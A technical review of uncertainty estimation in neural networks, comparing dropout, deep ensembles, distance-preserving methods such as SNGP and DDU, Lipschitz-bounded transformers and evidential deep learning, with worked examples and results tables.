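The early language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were all trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. Reports on newer models such as LLaMA don't mention dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether leaving it out is justified. They trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, at dropout rates from 0 to 0.3, with a single pass through the training text. The models without dropout had lower loss on held-out text. The Pythia models without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT without dropout was better at answering questions after fine-tuning. Higher rates hurt performance more, and using dropout for only the first 35% of training still hurt it somewhat.

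Dropout has little overfitting to prevent in a model that sees each text only once. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* that dropout helped when data were scarce. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on the same 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Without dropout, the loss on held-out text started rising after about 10,000 of roughly 43,000 steps. A dropout rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 51.3%, while a rate of 0.5 was too high. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, reached 50.0% without dropout, so much of the gain came from curbing overfitting in general.

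Neither study measured uncertainty, but they show when training with dropout, which Monte Carlo dropout requires, makes a network's predictions worse. It harms a language model trained on a single pass through a huge corpus, but not one trained on many passes through a small corpus. A developer may be able to avoid this harm by adding dropout only for fine-tuning, which often repeats its data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all their BERT models with dropout, whether or not pretraining had used it.

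### What dropout costs at prediction time

Leaving dropout on at prediction time can also make a trained network less accurate. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to judge whether answers and story continuations were correct. Ten were less accurate with a dropout rate of 0.1 than with dropout off. DeBERTa-v3-base fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. A RoBERTa model specialised in question answering fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing because half the test items were correct.

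This experiment probably overstates the problem. Caiado and Hahsler scored 100 passes separately and then averaged the accuracies, whereas Monte Carlo dropout averages the probabilities before scoring, which removes much of the noise. The test set also had only 200 items, so an accuracy near 74% has a standard error of about three points, compared with a fifth-largest loss of 4.4 points. Averaging the probabilities is unlikely to improve the RoBERTa model much, though, if its single passes are at chance level.

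Averaging did help in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), where the network labels every pixel of an image. Monte Carlo dropout raised the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0.736 for a single deterministic pass to 0.764, and cut ECE from 0.245 to 0.038. Averaging over random changes to the input image gave similar improvements. The paper also assigns the single pass an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting errors, reasoning that one pass contains no meaningful uncertainty estimate. This is a poor baseline, because the probability from a single pass can itself be used to detect errors, often with decent results.

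### Whether the dropout rate trades accuracy for uncertainty

*Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (2020) compared five dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.4 on networks that label the points of three-dimensional scans. The labels were best at a rate of 0.1, but negative log-likelihood (NLL) was lowest at 0.2, so choosing between these two rates involves a trade-off. At 0.4, the labels were much worse and NLL was also higher than at 0.2. Averaging more passes through the network improved the labels, especially at high rates, so part of the damage from a high rate comes from using too few passes.

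Other studies disagree about which dropout rate is best. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) used 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which gave high accuracy and likelihood. On ImageNet, even 0.1 performed badly with a ResNet-18, so the experiments used 0.05. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) studied models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. The selected rate was between 0.5 and 1 on most datasets, although no rate was clearly best. ECE often fell, but almost never significantly. On one dataset, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, got significantly worse.

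For mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) used 100 examples to choose a dropout rate for each pair of model and dataset. For four of the five models, the chosen rate was higher on the hardest dataset than on the other two. A good rate for one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, and users have to include the search for it when they estimate how much work the method takes.

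### Why averaging cannot raise the average loss

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. With M members, the averaged prediction is

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

The log loss of this average can never be higher than the average log loss of the members. To see why, let pₘ be the probability that member m gives the correct class, and let a be the average of these probabilities. The logarithm curves downwards, so it lies on or below its tangent line at a:

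log pₘ ≤ log a + (pₘ − a)/a

Averaging both sides over the members makes the last term vanish, because the differences pₘ − a add up to zero. That leaves (1/M) Σₘ log pₘ ≤ log a. Reversing the signs gives

−log a ≤ (1/M) Σₘ (−log pₘ)

If two ensemble members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their log losses are 0.105 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.399. Their average probability is 0.7, which has a loss of 0.357. The loss of the average probability is never higher than the members' mean loss on any input, so the same is true over the whole test set. This holds even if the members are correlated, poorly calibrated or inaccurate.

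An ensemble can still do worse than its best member, as it did here, where the first member alone had a loss of 0.105. This matters little when all members are built and trained the same way and have similar losses over the whole test set. The guarantee also doesn't extend to accuracy. If three members assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 to the correct one of two classes, two of them are right, but the average is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong. Its loss is still 0.84, lower than the members' mean of 1.11. In practice accuracy usually rises too, as it did when Shen and colleagues combined five ordinary networks.

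Ensembling can also worsen calibration. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that a fully calibrated network's average loss equals the average entropy of its predictions, where entropy is −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. Averaging members that disagree lowers the loss and raises the entropy, so the two are no longer equal, and an ensemble of fully calibrated members is underconfident. Ordinary networks are more often overconfident, and for them the same effect improves calibration.

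A single temperature can correct an ensemble that is too confident or too cautious overall, but not one that is too cautious on familiar inputs and too confident on unfamiliar ones. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) instead fits one temperature shared by all members and a factor that scales the differences between their logits. With a factor of 2, two members' logits of 3 and 1 become 4 and 0. Members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so the factor mostly changes the predictions there. On text classification tasks, five members corrected this way could have a lower NLL than as many as 50 members with ordinary temperature scaling.

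The inequality also applies to Monte Carlo dropout, with each pass as a member. The averaged prediction can't have a higher loss than the passes have on average, but every pass may be worse than the same network with dropout off. A deep ensemble avoids this problem because its members are networks that the developer would have trained anyway. It therefore takes more compute than a single network but doesn't have a higher log loss on average.

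### One larger network for the same compute

A developer with the resources to train several networks could train one larger network instead. Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that larger single networks can match the performance of ensembles. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two or three language models with single models of the same total size or training compute. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger single model, although the gap generally shrank as the models grew.

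Their explanation depends on two quantities. The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the minimum set by the unpredictability of the text. The spread, 0.042 in the two-member example above, is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. A pair therefore beats one model of twice the size when its spread is larger than the reduction in loss from doubling the size.

In the curves fitted to the Pythia models, doubling the size cuts the reducible loss by about 12%, so a pair beats a single model of twice the size only if its spread is more than about 12% of its members' reducible loss. Doubling the size also reduces the spread, but only by about 9%. The spread as a share of the reducible loss therefore grows slowly, by a factor of about 1.04 with each doubling, and ensembles should eventually win. This prediction assumes that both curves continue far beyond the sizes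 tested and depends on an uncertain estimate of the floor. On specialised material such as chess games and music notation, the spread could be several times larger, and some ensembles already won.

### Ensembles when data are limited

These comparisons change when developers run out of fresh text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They averaged the members' logits instead of their probabilities, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling so they add up to one. Before rescaling, the loss of the geometric mean equals the members' average loss. The geometric means add up to at most one, so rescaling can only raise the probabilities, and the ensemble's loss still can't exceed the members' average. With two classes, the members that gave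 the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 now give 0.75 together, a loss of 0.288.

The table gives the losses that Kim and colleagues reported. Those marked as limits are extrapolations to ever larger models or ever more members.

| Training method, 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Single model, usual weight decay, best size | 3.75 |
| Single 300-million-parameter model, tuned weight decay | 3.57 |
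| Single model, tuned weight decay, limit of size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, limit of number | 3.34 |
| The same, with members tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Limit of both size and number | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three models was enough to beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. This is a stronger result than a win at equal compute, because a larger single model should not match the ensemble however much compute it uses. The result depends on the members being large enough, as ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a worse limit than the single model.

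Ensembles also improved accuracy when Kim and colleagues continued training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One model averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, two together averaged 38.8%, and eight averaged 40.6%. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a similar advantage with 100 million tokens. Four models together had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than single models with the same training cost. In a simplified model with squared error, they derive the loss of an ensemble of E members as

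C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/E

C_self is the average squared error of one member, and C_cross is the average product of two members' errors on the same input. Errors that all members share stay in C_cross, and averaging cannot remove them. Averaging does reduce the error that members don't share, and in one version of this model, repeating the data eventually makes that error grow. This fits the language-model experiments, where ensembles reached their lowest loss later in training than single models.

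However, Yang and colleagues trained their models without dropout or weight decay, which seriously handicaps large models on repeated data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also used 100 million tokens, from a different dataset. Strong weight decay, tuned together with other settings, cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. This 0.46 improvement is more than twice the largest ensemble advantage that Yang and colleagues measured, so better tuning of their single models might have removed some of that advantage. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence because they tuned the weight decay of their single models, to as much as 32 times the usual value, and the ensembles still performed better.

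Kim and colleagues also found that the best members for a large ensemble are not the best single models. The ensembles did better when each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, which overfits each member more. A developer who trains members this way and later runs only one will have a worse model than ordinary tuning would have produced.

Running several models for every prediction takes a lot of compute, but a developer can train a single model to imitate them. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model reached a loss of 3.36 and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the compute per prediction. However, a single model has no members to compare, so it loses the disagreement that helped the ensemble detect epistemic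 uncertainty.

### Sharing weights or training

Other methods keep several members that share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short vectors. A member's matrix is the shared one multiplied, entry by entry, by the outer product of its two vectors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need 1,008,000 parameters instead of four million. This saves memory, but each prediction still requires a separate calculation for every member.

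A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network also saves that computation. During training, it takes several different inputs at once and learns to give a separate answer for each. At prediction time, the user fills every input slot with the same image, so one pass produces several answers to average. Only the first and last layers need to grow. But the ensemble members share one network's capacity, so a small network may have too little for each to predict well.

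The survey by Gillis and Trappenberg places BatchEnsemble among the methods whose members span the whole network, and MIMO among those whose members share a backbone. According to the survey, the strongest uncertainty estimates come only from the first group, with full deep ensembles as the gold standard, but this ranking does not cover accuracy.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much an ensemble loses when its members share part of their training. They trained one language model partway, then trained copies of it separately on the same remaining data, each in a different order. The spread among the copies equals the ensemble's improvement in loss over its average member, so the last column below applies to predictions as well as to uncertainty.

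| Point where a pair separates | Training cost, in full runs | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 100% |
| Halfway | 1.5 | 37% |
| After 90% of training | 1.1 | 18% |

Separating the two copies halfway through training saves a quarter of the training compute but loses almost two thirds of the benefit. If they separate at 90%, the second copy adds only a tenth of a run, and the fitted formula gives 18% of the benefit. That figure is an extrapolation, because the latest separation that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested was after 62.5% of training. It is probably too high, since the formula also gives 14% for two copies that never train apart, when the true value must be zero.

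LoRA ensembles share even more, because LoRA freezes a pretrained model and trains only small added matrices, so several members can use the same large model. In these experiments, LoRA pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of fully trained copies that separated at the same point. Mühlematter and colleagues reported good diversity and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification, but their comparison was with other models fine-tuned from a shared backbone, which is an easier standard than independently pretrained models.

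Developers can also train an ensemble's members to disagree by adding a loss term that penalizes similar predictions. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this, the members disagreed more at every model size, but mainly because each model got worse, and their higher individual losses largely cancelled the benefit of the added disagreement.

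## Networks constrained to preserve distances

Ensembles and dropout sampling estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several predictions. Another family of methods needs only one forward pass, because it estimates uncertainty from how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score does this with the features of an already trained network. The methods below change the training to make those distances more informative. They restrict what the network can compute, so a loss of accuracy would be unsurprising.

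### Feature collapse

Feature collapse can happen because a classifier needs only the information that separates its classes, and training does little to preserve the rest. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that learns to tell 0 from 1, which it could do just by checking for a straight line. A 7 also has straight lines, so the network might give it much the same features as a 1.

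The proposed cure is to keep the distances between inputs roughly intact inside the network. If f(x) stands for the features of input x and d for distance, every pair of inputs should satisfy

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

for some positive constants K_L and K_U. The lower bound rules out collapse, because different inputs must then have different features. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way, which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, associate with poor generalisation and a loss of robustness. The upper bound alone is a Lipschitz bound, and the two together make the network bi-Lipschitz.

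### Spectral normalisation and residual connections

The usual way to impose the upper bound is spectral normalisation. Most layers multiply their input by a weight matrix W, and the spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. During training, the method keeps estimating this norm and shrinks the matrix whenever the norm exceeds a chosen coefficient c:

W ← (c/‖W‖) · W, if ‖W‖ > c

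For example, suppose W multiplies differences along one direction by 3 and along another by 0.5. With c = 0.9, the rule multiplies the whole matrix by 0.3, so the two factors become 0.9 and 0.15. The first factor is now within the limit, but the layer shrinks differences along the second direction more than before, so spectral normalisation alone does not prevent collapse.

The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Such a block computes x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor a, it can move two inputs at most a · d closer together or further apart, where d is their original distance. When a is below 1, some distance must remain. Razzaq and Zhao (2026), in *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics*, give the result for a stack of blocks. With L blocks, the final distance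 lies between

(1 − a)^L · d and (1 + a)^L · d

This is why the method requires residual connections. ResNets and transformers have them, but older image networks such as VGG-16 do not.

Even when the guarantee holds, it can be very weak. With a = 0.5 and L = 10, the network may shrink a distance to about 0.001 times its original size or stretch it by a factor of about 58, so two pairs of inputs that start equally far apart could end up with distances that differ by a factor of 59,049. With a = 0.1 the range narrows to between 0.35 and 2.6, but each block can then change its input only slightly, and ten such blocks may be too inflexible for a difficult task. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) warns that users must tune the coefficient carefully to balance accuracy against distance awareness, which may discourage them from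 adopting the method.

Published settings don't always keep the coefficient below 1. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tuned it between 0.5 and 3. Their residual blocks contain two weight matrices each, so with c = 3 the factor a could be as large as 9. The lower bound would then be negative and guarantee nothing, since distances are never negative. Their network would lack a strict guarantee even with a small coefficient, because it sets negative numbers to zero after each addition, which can erase differences between inputs.

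A constraint this loose is unlikely to reduce accuracy much, because it acts only on matrices whose norm would otherwise exceed 3. But the guarantee can't explain any benefit of such a setting, so the evidence for using it has to come from experiments.

### SNGP, DUQ and DDU

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced *Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process* (SNGP), which combines spectral normalisation with a new output layer. The layer approximates a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions that usually give similar outputs for nearby inputs. A kernel k sets how strongly the outputs at two points are correlated. Here, k falls with the distance d between the points, for example as k = exp(−d²/2).

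The simplest case has a single training example. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, the variance of the function at distance d from the example is

1 − k²/1.1

This equals 0.09 at the example itself, 0.67 at a distance of 1, and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. The uncertainty therefore returns to its prior level far from the data, even if the predicted value there suggests high confidence.

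An exact Gaussian process for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would need a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. SNGP avoids this by turning the features h into M new numbers,

φ(h) = √(2/M) · cos(Ωh + b)

where Ω and b are random values that stay fixed during training. The products of these numbers for two inputs approximate the kernel. Each output is then a weighted sum of the M numbers, and only the weights of this sum need a posterior. A Laplace approximation for them uses an M × M matrix, with about a million entries for M = 1,024. By default, SNGP then rescales the logits according to their variance, so it needs no sampling. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) presents this as a practical baseline that changes ordinary training very little, and not as a better approximation to the exact Gaussian process.

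Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) replaces the softmax with one centroid per class, a typical point in feature space that is updated during training. The score for a class is exp(−d²/(2s²)), where d is the distance to that class's centroid and s is a length scale. DUQ predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to it as the uncertainty estimate. It uses a gradient penalty rather than spectral normalisation. This extra loss term discourages the output from changing too much or too little as the input changes, but it slows training considerably because the optimiser has to differentiate a gradient.

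Mukhoti and colleagues point out that DUQ cannot tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Suppose two centroids are 4 units apart and s = 1. A digit halfway between them is 2 units from each and scores exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 for both classes. An unfamiliar picture 2 units beyond one centroid also has a highest score of 0.14.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), proposed by Mukhoti and colleagues, makes fewer changes to a standard network. It trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. An input whose features have low density under these Gaussians counts as out-of-distribution. For inputs with high density, DDU uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities as a measure of ambiguity. DDU is a post-hoc detector on a network with modified training. It resembles the Mahalanobis score, except that each class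 has its own covariance. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the constrained network did well without the input perturbations and combination of several layers that Lee and colleagues had added to that score.

There is also some evidence that the architecture matters. On a difficult set of images unfamiliar to ImageNet classifiers, DDU had an AUROC of 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.517 with VGG-16. Softmax entropy had an AUROC of about 0.51 with both.

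Steger and colleagues argue that residual connections alone often preserve distances well enough. If so, a developer could fit the Gaussians to an existing ResNet without changing how it is trained. But residual connections evidently don't protect against a training recipe that damages the features. All the networks that Krumpl and colleagues tested had residual connections, and some recipes still made detection much worse.

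The full methods are harder to add to an already trained network. SNGP needs the training data and at least a new output layer, and its spectral normalisation must be applied during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), for example, trained all its networks from scratch.

### Accuracy and error detection on images

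Mukhoti and colleagues used each method to train 25 Wide ResNets, which have more features per layer than standard ResNets. They measured ECE after temperature scaling. The AUROC column shows how well each method separated CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | AUROC, house numbers | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.98% | 0.0085 | 0.944 | 80.26% |
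| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.0155 | 0.937 | did not converge |
| SNGP | 96.04% | 0.018 | 0.940 | 80.00% |
| DDU | 95.97% | 0.0085 | 0.979 | 80.98% |
| Ensemble of five | 96.59% | 0.0076 | 0.977 | 82.79% |

Spectral normalisation had almost no effect on accuracy in this comparison. SNGP and DDU stayed within 0.1 points of the plain network on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 one was slightly worse and the other slightly better. Only DUQ clearly lost accuracy. DDU also detected OOD inputs much better than the plain network, so at least here a developer could improve detection without losing accuracy.

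A year later, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* whether these methods also reveal when a network is wrong. They trained ResNet-50 networks and tested them on clean images and on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The AUROC columns below show how well the uncertainty score separated right predictions from wrong ones across all these images, while the accuracy columns cover only clean images. They call this separation calibration, although AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the predictions.

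| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Error AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 88.2% | 0.782 | 61.0% | 0.762 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 61.1% | 0.788 |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 60.9% | 0.635 |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | did not converge | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 61.5% | 0.818 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 62.8% | 0.824 |

The results for accuracy are similar, except that SNGP gained 2.1 points on CIFAR-10. Much of this gain may be due to the weak baseline, a plain ResNet-50. Shen and colleagues got 94.0% from a smaller ResNet-18 with SGD. With the stronger networks of Mukhoti and colleagues, SNGP gained only 0.06 points.

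Steger and colleagues also measured a gain that distance preservation can't explain. On a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, SNGP reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the original network. But training ten new linear output layers on the original network's features also gave 83.5%. The original output layer was apparently poor, and either replacement improved accuracy.

DUQ probably loses accuracy because of its output layer. Postels and colleagues attribute its failure on CIFAR-100 to the centroids, which become very noisy when there are many classes with few examples each. However, neither comparison separates the effect of the centroids from that of the gradient penalty.

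Postels and colleagues found that DDU detected errors poorly, but they tested its density score, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues rely on softmax entropy to find ambiguous inputs. A familiar-looking image can lie in a dense region of feature space and still be hard to classify. GRAM had the same weakness on ImageNet. A DDU user needs both scores to find mistakes as well as unfamiliar inputs.

SNGP detected errors better than the plain network on both datasets, but less well than dropout or the ensemble. Postels and colleagues also tested the methods on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel. SNGP labelled scenes slightly better than the plain network. In a driving simulator with changing light and rain, it was no better at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.853 against 0.854 for the plain network, although Postels and colleagues wrote that it was consistently better. DDU's density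 score had an AUROC of 0.467 in the simulator, which is worse than guessing.

Gillis and Trappenberg write in their review that SNGP matches the calibration and OOD detection of a deep ensemble with about as much computation as a single pass. However, in the comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues discussed above, SNGP's ECE on CIFAR-10 was more than twice the ensemble's, and its AUROC on house numbers was 0.940, compared with 0.977 for the ensemble.

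### Whether a stronger constraint gives better uncertainty estimates

If these methods work because they preserve distances, a stronger constraint should improve their uncertainty estimates, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with different constraint strengths, then tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. With a stronger constraint, the uncertainty score tended to be better at ranking right predictions above wrong ones for SNGP (correlation 0.58), but worse for DUQ (−0.83) and DDU (−0.30).

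These figures are weak evidence against the theory. The networks had only three hidden layers, and their description mentions no residual connections. Without such connections, spectral normalisation gives no lower bound. The signs for DDU and SNGP are also uncertain. A smaller coefficient means a stronger constraint, so if the calculation used the coefficient itself, both signs should be reversed. The result for DUQ does not have this problem.

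Postels and colleagues suspect that the distance measure is the cause. Spectral normalisation works with Euclidean distance, which compares images pixel by pixel. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by a few pixels can change most of the pixel values without changing what the picture shows. A network that preserved these distances faithfully would treat the shifted photograph as quite different from the original.

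### A test against known uncertainty

Tables of measurements may suit these methods better, because distance between rows is often more meaningful than distance between images. Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs of 13 real datasets, such as the chemical properties of wines, and generated artificial values to predict. They drew a function from a known prior and added noise of known size. This let them compute the correct posterior over functions, and therefore how uncertain a method ought to be about each input. They define the epistemic uncertainty at x as

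v(x) + (ŷ(x) − m(x))²

where m and v are the mean and variance of the correct posterior and ŷ is the method's prediction. If the posterior has mean 10 and variance 1, a method that predicts 12 should report an epistemic uncertainty of 1 + 4 = 5. The second term counts the method's own bias, which the spread of its predictions may not show.

In a comparison of 17 methods, each method's score was the rank correlation between its reported uncertainty and the correct uncertainty, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores for epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. A version of SNGP for regression scored 0.65, among the best. Deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on a network's features but does not constrain the network, scored 0.38.

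SNGP and deep kernel learning differ in other ways too, so Wizgall and colleagues tested spectral normalisation separately. They added it to eight other methods and retuned each one. As a control, they did the same with very strong weight decay, which does not aim to preserve distances. The table shows six of the eight methods. The last two columns give the prediction error as a multiple of the plain network's error, so values below 1 are improvements.

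| Method | Change in rank correlation, spectral normalisation | Error, spectral normalisation | Error, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | +0.103 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Evidential network | +0.109 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.006 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.002 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Bagging | −0.026 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| SWAG | −0.080 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| All eight, pooled | +0.040 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

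The evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over its prediction. Bagging trains the members of an ensemble on different samples of the data, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training.

Spectral normalisation improved the ranking by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from the features of a single network. It left deep ensembles and dropout essentially unchanged, since their estimates come from disagreement between predictions. It made bagging slightly worse and SWAG clearly worse.

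Wizgall and colleagues measured how well a network's features preserved the order of distances between nearby inputs. Spectral normalisation improved this measure by 0.21 on average, while strong weight decay, the control, improved it by only 0.01. With the Laplace approximation, networks that improved more on this measure also improved more in their uncertainty estimates, even after accounting for changes in accuracy. The evidential network showed no such relation, so its gain must have another cause. Without the constraint, deeper networks preserved distances less well, which suggests that the constraint could matter more in large networks, but none of the networks tested had more than four residual blocks.

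Spectral normalisation greatly improved predictions, contrary to the accuracy claim. Pooled over the eight methods, its error was 43% lower than that of the plain networks. Part of this gain arose because the plain networks had too little regularisation. They could use weight decay only up to 0.01, and the datasets had between 336 and 4,771 noisy training examples, which a network can easily overfit. Stronger weight decay cut the plain networks' error by 17%. Compared with these more strongly regularised networks, spectral normalisation still reduced the error by about 31%.

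This result probably won't carry over to large image classifiers, where Mukhoti and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy. But it shows that restricting a network can help when overfitting is the main problem. It also shows that better predictions don't guarantee better uncertainty estimates, since SWAG's error fell by 38% while its uncertainty ranking got worse.

Wizgall and colleagues also found that distance from the training data is a limited sign of unfamiliarity. They trained the methods on white wines and used red wines as the OOD inputs. Most red wines lie far from the white ones, and the Laplace approximation detected them with an AUROC of 0.933, or 0.982 with spectral normalisation. SNGP scored 0.976 and the ensemble 0.968. They then kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data. The red wines still had unusual combinations of properties, but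 the AUROC dropped to 0.547 for SNGP and 0.580 for the Laplace approximation with spectral normalisation. The ensemble scored higher, at 0.666. The matched test used only about 134 wines of each colour, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the drop.

### Strict bounds in transformers

None of these experiments imposed a tight bound on a whole network. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did so for language models in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They wanted to make training more stable and networks less sensitive to small changes, rather than to estimate uncertainty, and they limited only how far the network can stretch distances, not how far it can shrink them. Their results still show how much a strict upper bound can reduce predictive performance.

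A standard transformer has no such bound, partly because self-attention, which combines information from different words, can be arbitrarily sensitive to its input. Newhouse and colleagues changed how attention scales its scores, removed the layers that normalise activations, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. In a network with N layers, the average gives each block's input a weight of (N − 1)/N and its output a weight of 1/N. If a block does not stretch distances, this average does not stretch them either, whereas an ordinary residual sum can double them at every block. They also limited the norms of the weight matrices throughout training.

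They measured accuracy as the share of tokens in web text that a model with 145 million parameters predicted correctly.

| Model | Bound on stretching | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Strict constraint | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Loose constraint | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Looser constraint | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

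The strict bound reduced accuracy by nearly half. The constrained model matched the baseline only with a bound of 10^264, which excludes almost nothing, and with four times as much training text. The constrained models also lacked several components of the baseline. Training failed completely when a model had neither those components nor any limit on its weights.

The calculated bounds are worst cases and may greatly overstate how sensitive the networks are. In the model with the bound of 10^264, the largest activation on a sample of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

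A strict bound reduced performance much less on easier tasks. A small image classifier with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of one with a bound of 7,619, and it was more robust to deliberately altered images. On Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a bound below 2 had a lower loss than a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

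Uncertainty methods usually use bounds at the loose end of this range. With c = 3 and two matrices per block, ten residual blocks could stretch distances by a factor of up to 10^10. The small changes in accuracy for SNGP and DDU are therefore consistent with the large loss under a strict bound. A meaningful guarantee for a language model would require a much tighter constraint than these methods use, as well as a lower bound, which Newhouse and colleagues did not impose.

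## Changed losses, with Dirichlet outputs and training on outliers

Evidential deep learning and outlier exposure change the loss, whereas the distance-preserving methods restrict what a network's layers can compute. Evidential deep learning trains the network to output a distribution over class probabilities, and outlier exposure penalises confident predictions on images that belong to none of the classes. Each needs only one network and one forward pass, so any drop in accuracy has to come from the training.

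### Evidence in place of a softmax

Sensoy and colleagues proposed evidential deep learning for classification in 2018. The network's last step turns each logit oₖ into a number eₖ that can't be negative, called the evidence for class k. The usual choices are ReLU, which is max(0, o), softplus, which is log(1 + exp(o)), and exp(o). The evidence then sets the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one:

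αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ/S, u = K/S

K is the number of classes and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence for any class and falls as the total evidence grows.

| Evidence | α | S | Probabilities | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0, 0) | (13, 1, 1) | 15 | 0.87, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.2 |
| (4, 4, 4) | (5, 5, 5) | 15 | 0.33 each | 0.2 |
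| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.33 each | 1 |

A softmax network outputs only the probabilities, which are the same in the last two rows. An evidential network can in principle distinguish an image that looks equally like three classes from one that looks like nothing in the training data.

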